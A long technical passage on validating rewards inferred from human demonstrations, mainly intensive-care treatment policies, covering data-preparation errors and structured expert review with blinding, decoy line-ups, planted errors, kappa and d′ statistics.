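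The hand-written reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, so a clinician would find little in it to object to.

The program simulates a patient's course by starting from a recorded state, drawing a treatment from the learned policy, and then drawing the next state from its estimates of how patients respond. It repeats this until the stay ends or reaches 20 steps. The researchers, one of whom was a physician, chose two patients for close reading. One was in a state where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave. The other had actually died but survived in all five simulations.

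The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both fluids and vasopressors. In two of five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of the simulations she was still on vasopressors when she left. In practice, doctors wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before discharge. The second patient had advanced lung cancer, and the simulated treatment of limited fluids and vasopressors could not plausibly have saved him.

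Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two cases are weak evidence, so they looked for each problem in the full dataset. They traced the early discharges to the 20-step limit. Many patients were still in intensive care at that point, but the data recorded their eventual survival or death as if the stay had ended there. The model has no measure of elapsed time, so it spreads these artificial endings over earlier steps.

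Suppose, for example, that every stay lasts exactly 20 steps and all patients look alike. One step in 20 ends a stay, so the model gives each step a 5% chance of being the last. About 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of its simulated stays then end within five steps, or 20 hours, although no real stay is that short.

The high vasopressor doses seem to come from small samples. In the first patient's state, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients given the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. The program recommended the aggressive treatment because its observed survival rate was higher, but even if it were no better than the usual one, all six patients would still survive 0.92⁶ = 61% of the time. This pattern was common. Among the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99, while the policy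 recommended them in 87.

The discharges on vasopressors probably result from the four-hour steps. The data record the highest dose in each step, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still appears to leave on it. Among real patients discharged alive, 4.9% appeared to leave on vasopressors. In the simulations the figure was 52.8%, because the policy had learned to use this combination to reach survival.

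A reviewer could not have found these faults by studying the two reward values, because the faults lay in how the data were prepared and in the model of how patients respond. Inferring the reward would not have removed them. Only one of the researchers' concerns was about the reward itself. The second patient's doctors may already have been aiming for comfort, while the program was still maximising survival. Even this concern became apparent from the patient's notes rather than from the reward values.

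Ji and colleagues suggest also using their method to check learned rewards. Roboticists already do something similar when they draw planned routes on a cost map. But an absurd trajectory can come from an error in either the reward or the patient model, so developers should investigate both before changing the weights.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, have since tested how much harm fixed time steps can do. They found that 43 of 50 healthcare studies that trained programs on old records used fixed steps. One common method pairs each treatment with measurements from the previous step. If a nurse measures high glucose at 1 o'clock and raises the insulin at 2, and both fall in the same step, the data show the insulin first and the high glucose afterwards. In real intensive care records, this method reversed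 the order of more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose reading prompted an insulin change or an insulin change prompted a reading.

Frost and colleagues then trained programs on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. With four-hour steps, every program performed worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, yet evaluations on the same processed data predicted large improvements. The simulation is simpler than a real ward, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. The reversal could be especially misleading for IRL, because a program trained on data in which high glucose follows extra insulin might infer that clinicians wanted high glucose.

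### What the successful finds share

| What looked wrong | What explained it |
|---|---|
| A band of low risk at long clotting times | The laboratory had changed its procedure |
| Long stays lowered the risk of readmission | The window started at admission |
| Asthma lowered the risk of death | Asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care |
| Heart rate had no effect between 40 and 120 | The data recorded these values as zero |
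| Blood-pressure drugs predicted high blood pressure | Existing patients had slipped through the filter |
| Patients went home on vasopressors | Each step recorded only the highest dose |

In these cases somebody noticed a specific result that needed explaining, not just that the model looked wrong, so they could check the data or the code that had prepared them. They also needed to know how the numbers had been produced on the ward and in the database, and a clinician or programmer alone may not know both. In Glasgow, the clinicians recognised that the effect of long stays was backwards, and the data scientists found out why. The Münster team included a physician who was responsible for the data systems.

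The six errors that reviewers found were odd shapes, reversed effects and impossible events, which is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to look for similar errors in a reward. None of the six was a weight with the right sign but the wrong size, so they provide little evidence about whether reviewers would notice if a reward gave an hour on the ventilator twice the weight it should.

Readable models also make it easy to correct a curve without finding the cause. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician reviewed a model of sepsis risk fitted to data on 26,564 children. The predicted risk fell as breathing became slower, contrary to clinical knowledge, and fluctuated as it became faster. The team used an editing tool to raise the risk at low breathing rates and smooth out the fluctuations. Such edits can make a model safer, but the cause of a strange curve may also affect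 other curves. For example, changing the asthma weight in the 1990s model would not have corrected the error for chest pain.

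## Running a structured review and acting on it

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's intensivist had no written expectations to compare the reward with, and nobody tested his explanations for its surprises. A structured review corrects both weaknesses, and developers can borrow most of the steps from fields that have checked models for longer. *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) presents guidance on health-care models from a task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and SMDM. By its definition, experts assess face validity by evaluating a model's structure, data sources, assumptions and results, whereas the intensivist judged mainly the results.

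Eddy and colleagues consider comparisons with real-world events stronger validation than expert opinion. Sargent adds in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2015) that high confidence in a model is usually impossible if nobody can collect data on how the real system behaves. Nobody can observe a demonstrator's goal, so even a well-run review leaves considerable doubt.

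### Choosing the question and the reviewers

Developers should first tell reviewers whether to judge the reward against what the demonstrators were pursuing or what a machine ought to pursue. If both matter, the form needs a separate answer for each. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) calls for a separate check for each question a model is meant to answer. A model can also be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, so the form should state which patients or terrain the reward is for.

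Sargent says a model can be judged by its developers, its users, or an independent third party. Developers often judge their own models, but he considers users a better choice, and he recommends a third party when the risks are high or the public has to accept the results. For an inferred reward, the reviewers should at least be people who did not pick the features, because otherwise they are partly judging their own choices.

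Reviewers find it hard to stay independent if they join early. Sargent prefers third parties to check each stage while developers are still building the model, which makes sense for features because a missing one is easier to add before the weights are fitted. But a reviewer whose suggestion the developers adopt has helped pick the features, so somebody else should judge the fitted weights.

### Checking the feature list

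Nurse researchers use the content validity index to check whether a questionnaire asks about the right things, and it also works for feature lists. Each expert rates the relevance of each item from 1 to 4, and the item's index is the share of experts who rate it 3 or 4. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) suggests that an index of 0.78 or more from at least three experts is evidence of good content validity. A panel of three or four must be unanimous to reach 0.78, since one dissent lowers the index to 0.67 or 0.75, but a panel of five can reach it with one dissent.

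The same paper adjusts the index for chance agreement. If five experts decided by tossing coins, the probability that exactly four would approve an item is 5/32, or about 16%. The adjusted value for four approvals out of five is therefore (0.80 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.76.

Researchers still use these thresholds. *Design and psychometric properties of the Persian knowledge, attitude, and practice*, a 2026 study of a microplastics questionnaire, used ten experts and required 0.78 for each item and more than 0.90 for the whole scale. The index for a scale is usually the average over its items, so it can be high even when one item scores low. If nine features score 1.0 and the tenth scores 0.2, the average is still 0.92.

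Experts who rate a list of features may not notice what is missing from it, so developers should ask them to write down what they would consider in the task before showing them the list. The index also measures only relevance. Experts may all agree that lactate belongs in the reward even if its weight has the wrong sign.

### Writing down expectations

Before seeing the fit, each reviewer writes down on a form what a sensible reward would look like. Sargent notes that experts on a system often know the direction and rough size of its outputs. The form should ask for both, because correct signs alone are weak evidence when features are correlated. It should ask for ranges instead of exact numbers and accept "no expectation" as an answer, since a forced guess can lead to a pointless objection.

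An invented form for an intensive-care reward might include these entries:

| Item | Expectation | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Higher is worse above 2 | The reward rises anywhere above 4 |
| Boundary between low and acceptable mean blood pressure | 55 to 65 mmHg | Below 50 mmHg |
| Putting a patient back on the ventilator | As bad as 12 to 48 extra hours on it | Less bad than one extra hour |
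| Size of the creatinine penalty | No expectation | None |

With this form, the intensivist would have had to record the 47 mmHg cut-off as a failure before explaining it. The third row would have flagged Yu and colleagues' weights, which, at face value, make putting a patient back on the ventilator about as bad as four extra minutes on it.

The last column matters because people can loosen a standard once they know the result. Sargent recommends that developers and sponsors agree before development starts on how they will judge a model, and specify the acceptable accuracy then or soon afterwards. Hegselmann and colleagues also settled their four kinds of problem in advance, but left more room for judgement about when to remove a curve. Developers also need to decide how many reviewers must object before a reward is rejected, and which mismatches call only for an investigation.

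A reviewer's expectations can be wrong, particularly about what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. For example, a reviewer from another hospital may expect a blood-pressure target that the recorded doctors never used. Developers can reduce this risk by asking reviewers separately what they would aim for and what they think the recorded doctors aimed for.

### A physiotherapist who answered first

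Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, had a reviewer answer first, though the reviewer was judging a program's decisions, not its weights. The program plans arm exercises, played as computer games, for people recovering from a stroke. After a session it can keep the same game, switch to a similar one, move on to a harder type or go back to an easier one. Its reward is hand-written, with +50 for an improving trend, −75 for a worsening one and −150 for low success at high difficulty.

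One physiotherapist reviewed 72 cases. For 36 real sessions, the physiotherapist watched a video and saw the participant's profile and the game settings. The other 36 cases were artificial, each described by a set of performance values. In every case the physiotherapist chose one of the four actions before learning which one the program had recommended. The two agreed in 63 cases, or 87.5%.

Answering first kept the physiotherapist from starting with the program's recommendation and finding reasons for it. But the physiotherapist had helped set the priorities in the reward, and Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. The physiotherapist had also examined the program's design and policy before starting on the cases. The real sessions came from three healthy people, not stroke patients. It is also unclear whether, in the 63 cases, the two choices matched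 or the physiotherapist accepted the program's choice after seeing it.

High agreement on actions is also weak evidence that the numbers in the reward are right. Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues found that the policy was robust to the size of the −150 penalty, and that changing individual weights had less effect than retraining the program. The physiotherapist could therefore have agreed with most recommendations even if the penalty had been much too large. A review of weights has to include questions about the weights as well as the decisions.

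### Rating alone, then discussing

Once the developers reveal the fit, each reviewer works alone and rates every item separately as expected, surprising but possible, implausible, or impossible to judge. Rating items separately makes reviewers less likely to accept the whole fit because a few curves look right. Working alone prevents them from deferring to a senior colleague's first remark, and gives the developers independent verdicts to compare. The Münster team read its curves together, so it had no independent verdicts.

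The reviewers then meet to discuss the items they disagreed on or found surprising. They need not all agree, since one reviewer may know something that the others don't, such as a change in a laboratory's procedure. Reviewers can change their ratings after the discussion, but the developers should keep both sets, because only the first set shows what each person noticed without help.

During the discussion, someone records every explanation offered for a surprise and something else that should be true if it is correct. The intensivist suggested that doctors might act at 55 mmHg to keep a patient's blood pressure from reaching 47. If so, the records should show treatment usually starting or increasing around 55. If the developers had found that it usually started at 47, his explanation would have failed. An explanation that nobody can check leaves the item unresolved and should not count as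 approval.

Sargent also recommends summary tables in which evaluators state their confidence in each conclusion, often as low, medium or high. A developer can then distinguish a weight that everyone expected from one that three people accepted without much confidence.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers rate 20 weights as plausible or implausible:

| | Reviewer B: plausible | Reviewer B: implausible |
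|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: plausible | 14 | 2 |
| Reviewer A: implausible | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 weights, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, is much lower. In the notation of *Beyond kappa*, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Each reviewer calls 16 weights (80%) plausible and 4 (20%) implausible. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "plausible" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the weights and "implausible" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ = 0.68 and

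κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The gap arises because two people who approve most things will often agree whether or not they look carefully. Random verdicts at the same approval rates would match on 13.6 weights on average. The reviewers matched on 16, which is only 2.4 of the 6.4 possible matches beyond chance. If they had agreed that eight weights were plausible and eight implausible, with the same four disagreements, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60.

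*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme example. Two examiners made a yes-or-no judgement about each of 60 eyes and agreed on 53 of them (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes". Kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that 27 of the agreements were "yes" and 26 were "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Careful reviewers can still get a low kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that raters may give mostly the same verdict because they correctly recognise that it fits most cases, and that kappa does not account for this expertise. However, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that lopsided verdicts can also come from a rater who tends to favour one answer. The 20 ratings cannot show whether the reward is mostly sound or the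 reviewers are lenient. To find out, developers would have to include some weights they know to be wrong.

Reporting agreement on each verdict separately is more useful. When one reviewer calls a weight plausible, the other agrees 14 times in 16 (87.5%). When one calls a weight implausible, the other agrees only 2 times in 4. Developers act on objections, and in this example half of the objections depend on who reviewed the weights.

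With only 20 weights, kappa is also imprecise. Its standard error here is roughly √(0.8 × 0.2/20)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.28, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.92, which means the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to close to perfect.

### Responding to an objection

When a reviewer objects, the team should investigate the cause before changing the reward, because the right response depends on it. They should check the data first, since many of the known errors in clinical models began there and correcting the data may change every weight.

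| What the investigation finds | Response | What to tell reviewers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong unit, code or time window | Correct the data and refit | Any weight may have changed, so they need to see all of them |
| The weight varies widely between refits | Show the range, or combine the feature with correlated ones | The objection applied to one fit |
| Demonstrators used information that the model lacks | Add a feature | The meaning of the other weights may have changed |
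| The data barely determine a sign that matters for safety | Constrain the sign | The developers chose the sign |
| Few demonstrations show how to handle the feature | Collect more | Whether demonstrators knew what the developers were looking for |
| The reward describes the demonstrators correctly | Keep it as a description, and write a different goal for the machine | Which of the two they are judging |

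Refitting shows whether an odd weight is stable, as long as developers report every fit and not only one that nobody questions.

A new feature needs to do more than make an odd weight look normal. If doctors were responding to something the model lacked, such as a patient's wish for comfort care, adding it should also improve predictions of decisions that the developers held back from the fit. If it doesn't, the new feature may only have shifted the problem to another weight.

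Constraining the sign of a weight can be sensible if a machine will act on the reward. The developers should compare how well the model predicts held-out behaviour with and without the constraint. A small difference suggests that the demonstrations contain little evidence about the sign. If the constraint makes predictions much worse, the demonstrators' behaviour conflicts with it, and the developers still have to find out why.

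Sometimes the reviewer dislikes an accurate result, such as drivers' preference for speeding. The developers can accept the finding and still refuse to build it into a navigation system.

### Asking about an uncertain feature

A weight near zero can mean that demonstrators did not care about a feature or that they never showed how to handle it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot cannot infer whether the laptop matters.

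Their method treats high variance in a feature's values across demonstrations as a warning that the person may have neglected it, because people who attend to a feature tend to produce similar values each time. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who care about each feature and demonstrators who don't, then compare the real variance with both. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

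Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. On a normalised scale, the quality of the robot's choices rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. After watching the robot, they often misidentified the neglected feature.

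Much of this gain depended on how the researchers fitted the reward. After the robot named a feature, they gave the new demonstrations extra influence over that feature's weight. Without this adjustment, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When they applied the same adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature did not reduce participants' workload, and participants did not clearly prefer it.

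A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The program keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and picks pairs of movements whose comparison should be most informative. In simulation, after five questions, the quality of its choices was on average 13.0% higher than with a standard method of choosing questions. In another 12-person study, both this way of choosing questions and telling people which feature to focus on improved the learned reward. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people who had guided the robot by hand in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

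If the program misclassifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and asks about it, it discards a good weight and performs worse until people's answers restore that weight. Asking about one feature for too long can also hurt performance. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance rose and then declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

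In both studies the researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and always named the right feature. The results therefore show how well people can convey a goal they have been given, but not how well a robot can discover an unstated one. A reviewer could still use the method to follow up a suspicious zero weight. Clinicians, who cannot treat past patients again, could compare two patient histories that differ mainly in creatinine.

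Such questions can also change the expert's answers. A doctor who rarely thinks about creatinine may start giving it weight once somebody mentions it. The resulting reward might be a better goal for a machine but a less accurate description of what the doctor normally does, so developers should record prompted and unprompted evidence separately.

### Why a revised reward needs a fresh panel

Sargent recommends checking face validity in every round of development and validating the model again after any change. This is good advice for improving a reward. But if developers keep editing until the same reviewers approve, the approval is weak evidence that the reward is right, because the process was almost certain to end in approval.

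The reviewer in the earlier example approves 90% of right rewards and 20% of wrong ones, so one approval raises a developer's belief that the reward is right from 50% to 82%. Suppose the developer responds to each rejection with a cosmetic change and resubmits the reward, for up to five reviews in total. If the verdicts are independent, a wrong reward gets approved with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and a right one almost always does. Approval then raises the developer's belief from 50% to only 60%.

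Real edits may be better or worse than this. Some correct genuine errors, so the reward improves even as the reviewers' approval loses value. Others change only what the reviewers complained about, much as the teachers in Popham's example built portfolios to match the published criteria. A fault that the reviewers cannot see will remain after every round, even as the reward looks more sensible to them.

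A new panel restores much of the lost value. Its members should not have seen earlier versions, and they should write down their expectations before judging the reward, which the developers have agreed not to change during the review. With the same invented numbers, an independent reviewer's approval would raise the belief from 60% to 87%. The gain is smaller if the new reviewers trained with the old ones, so it helps to recruit from another hospital or laboratory.

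Fresh reviewers are scarce, so developers should reserve some at the start, as they reserve data for testing. With six clinicians, three could comment on successive drafts while the other three see only the final reward. If the second group rejects it and the developers revise it again, that group is no longer fresh. The developers should report the rejection along with any later approval, because trying new panels until one approves would bring back the original problem.

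## Blinding reviewers and testing them with decoys and planted errors

Even a fresh panel usually knows which reward is under review and can guess that the developers want it approved. Developers can blind the reviewers by hiding which reward is the fitted one. They can also find out how far to trust a reviewer's verdict by including rewards they know to be wrong.

### What developers can hide

A blinded reviewer does not know which reward a program learned, which one somebody set by hand, or which one the developers favour. Developers should also withhold accuracy figures, because a clinician who hears that a reward predicts 75% of decisions has a reason to excuse its oddities. The person running the session can accidentally reveal which reward is which, so a program should ideally shuffle the rewards without anyone in the room knowing the order.

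Reviewers can also tell a learned reward from a hand-set one by its appearance. Hand-set weights tend to be round numbers, like the +10 and −200 in the flight study, while learned ones rarely are. Putting every reward on the same scale and rounding to the same number of digits solves this. Cost maps are harder to disguise, since learned maps often have blurrier edges than hand-made ones. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical charts. If designers draw the real data in a different colour from the simulated data, the colour itself creates a visible difference, so they can no longer test whether viewers see one in the data.

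Developers cannot blind reviewers to their own expectations. *Prospects for interactive and dynamic graphics* explains that researchers who test charts on viewers remove the context to avoid biasing them. But a clinician has to know that a curve is for lactate in order to judge it, and what they already believe about lactate will then influence their judgment.

No published IRL study appears to have blinded its reviewers to which reward was the learned one. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's intensivist saw only the learned reward, and most of the roboticists judged maps they had made themselves. Muslimani and colleagues' participants chose between unlabelled rewards, but people had written those by hand. In other blinded tests, people tried to tell recorded walking paths from paths generated by an IRL model, but they saw only the movement, not the reward. *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery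 Training and beyond*, which learns a reward from people's recorded movements in practice tasks for keyhole surgery, says that validating learned rewards "remains an open question" and leaves review by an independent expert to future work.

### The line-up

A blinded review can use a design from statistics. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) adapted the police line-up to charts. A viewer sees the chart of the real data among 19 charts of simulated data that lack the pattern in question, and picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lacked the pattern, the viewer would pick their chart one time in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

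In one example, Buja and colleagues plotted the wages of male high-school drop-outs against work experience, with a separate curve for each racial group. The curves differed, but curves fitted to small groups always differ somewhat, so they shuffled the race labels 19 times and redrew the curves to see how far apart they would be if race made no difference. Rewards fitted to scrambled behaviour, the negative controls described earlier, can serve the same purpose.

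Few clinicians would read 20 heat maps, so a practical line-up for rewards might contain the fitted reward and four decoys. The reviewer answers a question such as "Which of these best describes what the recorded doctors were trying to do?" A reviewer who guesses has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so one reviewer judging one line-up can't produce a p-value below 0.2, however confident the reviewer is.

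Several reviewers can do better. If n reviewers choose independently, the probability that at least k of them pick the fitted reward by luck is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. For four or more out of six, this is 0.0154 + 0.0015 + 0.0001, or about 0.017. Three or more out of six would happen by luck about 10% of the time.

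A failed line-up is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) defines a line-up's power as the probability that enough observers pick the real chart to rule out luck, and notes that this depends on the strength of the pattern and each observer's ability. If every reviewer has a 60% chance of picking the fitted reward, a panel of six gets four correct picks only 54% of the time. A panel of twelve needs six correct picks (p = 0.019) and gets them 84% of the time.

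These calculations assume that the reviewers choose independently, which is doubtful if they all see the same line-up. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 online observers picked the real chart from a line-up. With 20 charts, the formula above would give a p-value of about 0.001, but the paper reports 0.0171. The shared line-up could explain the gap, because one eye-catching decoy can draw everyone's attention. If six reviewers had identical taste, they would always agree, so their six picks would count as one and the p-value would be 0.2 again.

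Developers can reduce this dependence by splitting the demonstrations into six parts, fitting a reward to each, and giving every reviewer a different fit with its own decoys. The fits will be noisier because each uses less data. Recruiting reviewers from several hospitals also helps. *Clinical acceptability of automated radiation treatment planning* describes a blinded comparison by 14 oncologists, each from a different institution.

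For a line-up, *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) requires observers who have not seen the real chart and researchers to choose in advance how they will make the decoys. Reviewers should also be able to answer "none of these". This option can only lower the chance of a lucky pick, and without it a reviewer who finds all five rewards absurd still has to choose one.

Buja and colleagues propose a second protocol, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, to measure how readily a person sees patterns in noise. The viewer looks at a series of charts of simulated data and reports any discoveries, all of which are false. The viewer must not know whether the series includes the real chart, because people who know everything is noise stop looking carefully. Developers could give a clinician the same test with a series of scrambled fits and count how many the clinician interprets as a meaningful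 treatment goal.

### What each decoy tests

The choice of decoys determines what a successful line-up is evidence for.

| Decoy | What picking the fitted reward suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A reward fitted to scrambled behaviour | The real behaviour left a recognisable mark on the reward | Whether the trade-offs are right |
| Weights that an expert set by hand | Reviewers think the learned reward describes the demonstrators better than the expert's guess does | Whether either one is accurate |
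| A reward fitted to another hospital or driver | The reward captures something particular to these demonstrators | Whether it also contains errors common to both fits |
| A plausible reward known to be wrong | Reviewers can judge more than the signs of the weights | Whether they would notice a different fault |

Scrambled fits are the easiest decoys to make and usually the easiest to reject. Hand-set weights are much harder to reject because a person chose them to look reasonable. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the learned reward weighted lateral and speed stability 1.6 times as heavily as vertical stability, and a flight instructor might well prefer the hand-set penalties, even though they performed poorly. A fit from another hospital works as a decoy only if the reviewer knows how the recorded doctors practise, and it should use the same features and method as the fit under test.

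Developers can make a plausible reward that is known to be wrong by changing one trade-off in a sensible reward until it predicts held-out decisions clearly worse. For example, they might keep every sign the same but make an extra hour on the ventilator count ten times as much. If the change doesn't worsen the predictions, they can't be sure the altered reward is wrong, and it should not go into the line-up as a known error.

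A line-up in which only the fitted reward looks sensible proves little. Suppose the four decoys are scrambled fits that reward obvious signs of illness. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a reviewer would pick the fitted reward 95% of the time if it is right, and 90% of the time if it has sensible signs but badly wrong trade-offs. One reviewer's pick would then raise a developer's belief that the reward is right from 50% to only 51%. If all six reviewers picked it, the p-value of 0.00006 would rule out guessing, but the developers would still know almost nothing about the trade-offs.

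If all four decoys look sensible too, a reviewer might pick the learned reward 50% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Fewer reviewers will pick it, but a single pick raises the developer's belief that the reward is right from 50% to 71%.

### Blinded comparisons in other fields

People who build simulations have long used a similar test. Buja and colleagues recount that astronomers in 1954 made an artificial photographic plate with about 2,700 invented galaxies to see whether their model of the sky looked like the real sky. Schruben (1980), in *Establishing the Credibility of Simulations*, proposed a version of the Turing test in which people who know a system well try to tell its real output from a simulation's. If they succeed, developers can use their reasons to fix the simulation.

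In *A Turing Test for Crowds*, Webster and Amos (2019) showed 384 students real and simulated crowds. The students could reliably separate the two kinds, but most could not say which was real. Reviewers of rewards might likewise notice that one reward in a line-up differs from the rest and reject it for that reason. Developers should therefore record both which reward a reviewer finds most different and which one the reviewer believes.

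Some of the best blinded comparisons come from radiotherapy, where a treatment plan specifies how much radiation reaches the tumour and the organs around it. A plan makes trade-offs similar to those in a reward, and there is no single correct plan. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) had physicians use preset criteria to compare a machine's plan with a human's for 100 patients with prostate cancer. The physicians considered 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human ones.

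UHN's hospital announcement *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) reports that physicians preferred the machine's plan 83% of the time for 50 patients who had already been treated. The figure fell to 61% for another 50 patients, who would receive whichever plan was chosen. According to the announcement, the two groups of patients were similar and the oncologists did not know which plan was which. One of the researchers suggests that physicians may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. Most reviews of rewards resemble the reviews of already treated patients, in that a reviewer's mistake has no consequences for anyone, so their approval rates may also be too high.

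In a newer trial, oncologists preferred the human plans more often. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional human plans with automated ones for 22 patients. Oncologists chose the conventional plan 11 times and the automated one 4 times, called them equivalent 6 times and rejected both once. The researchers randomised the plans' identifiers and used oncologists who had not drawn the conventional targets. However, the automated targets were consistently smaller, with a median volume of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68, so an oncologist who had noticed this tendency could have guessed which plan was automated.

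### Planted errors and d′

Developers use a line-up to test the reward and planted errors to test the reviewer. To plant errors, they put known faults into some rewards and mix these with sound ones. They then measure the catch rate, which is the share of faults the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer flags.

The statistic d′ (read "d-prime") combines the two:

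d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer flags sound and faulty items equally often. Suppose a clinician catches 6 of 10 faults and flags 2 of 10 sound weights. Then d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. A more suspicious colleague who catches 8 faults and flags 4 sound weights also has a d′ of 1.1. The two can tell good weights from bad equally well, and differ only in how much doubt it takes to make them object.

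Ten items of each kind are too few to estimate the clinician's d′ precisely. The standard error is about 0.6, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 2.3. That includes zero, which would mean no ability to tell the two kinds apart. With 40 of each and the same rates, the interval would be 0.5 to 1.7.

A perfect score on a small test can also mislead. A reviewer who misses 26% of faults would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so catching all ten shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 10%, a reviewer would have to catch 29 faults without a miss.

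The best example again comes from radiotherapy. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 5 of 20 automatically generated plans and gave the plans to five physicists for a routine check. The errors were either a wrong dose or a wrong margin, the extra space around the target that allows for movement. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never objected to a correct one.

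Two physicists did not comment on the margins and missed every error in them. The other three caught all four wrong margins but also flagged many of the 16 correct ones. The table shows their results, with d′ calculated after adding half an item to each count, because z is infinite for a perfect score.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 0.2 |
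| Second | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 0.8 |
| Third | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 1.6 |

The first of these three reviewers could hardly tell wrong margins from right ones, although all three had perfect catch rates. The physicists explained that they had measured margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions, or recreated them in other software that draws them slightly differently. They could check a dose by comparing one number with the written directive. This suggests that reviewers of rewards will also do better when a trade-off is expressed as a single number than when they have to work it out from a map.

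Developers also need to decide what counts as catching a fault. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud, got distracted, and approved all the scans anyway. The study scored this therapist at 33%. A clinician who calls a weight "a bit odd" and then approves the reward has noticed the fault but left it in the reward.

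### Simulated demonstrators with unusual goals

The strongest test uses a simulated demonstrator, such as a doctor or driver, whose goal the developers chose. They write a reward that no expert would expect, such as one that gives more weight to prescribing few drugs than to controlling blood pressure. They then infer a reward from the demonstrator's behaviour and compare it with the one they wrote, which they can't do when the true reward is unknown.

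An unusual goal tests both the method and the reviewers better than an ordinary one. If the simulated doctor wants healthy patients, a method that merely repeats its designers' assumptions can produce the right answer, and a reviewer can approve it from general knowledge. If the doctor instead puts conserving drugs first, these shortcuts give the wrong answer. Reviewers who call the correctly inferred reward a mistake are judging by their expectations. The imagined drivers who cross every pit would test the method in the same way.

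The reviewers need a fair chance, so they should see some of the simulated doctor's decisions along with the reward. They should judge only whether the reward describes how this doctor behaves, because a reviewer who objects that no doctor should behave this way is right but is answering a different question. One good format is a line-up of rewards that includes a conventional one as a decoy. If reviewers pick the decoy much more often than chance, even after seeing decisions that contradict it, their approval of a real reward that looks conventional deserves little weight.

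Researchers already use unusual goals to test IRL methods, though without reviewers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) uses a 16 × 16 grid on which a simulated agent's reward favours even rows over odd ones. The paper's method, which learns from worse demonstrations as well as the best ones, recovered this preference. An older method, which guarantees behaviour close to the expert's, returned unreliable weights. A reviewer who saw the stripes on a cost map would probably mistake them for a bug.

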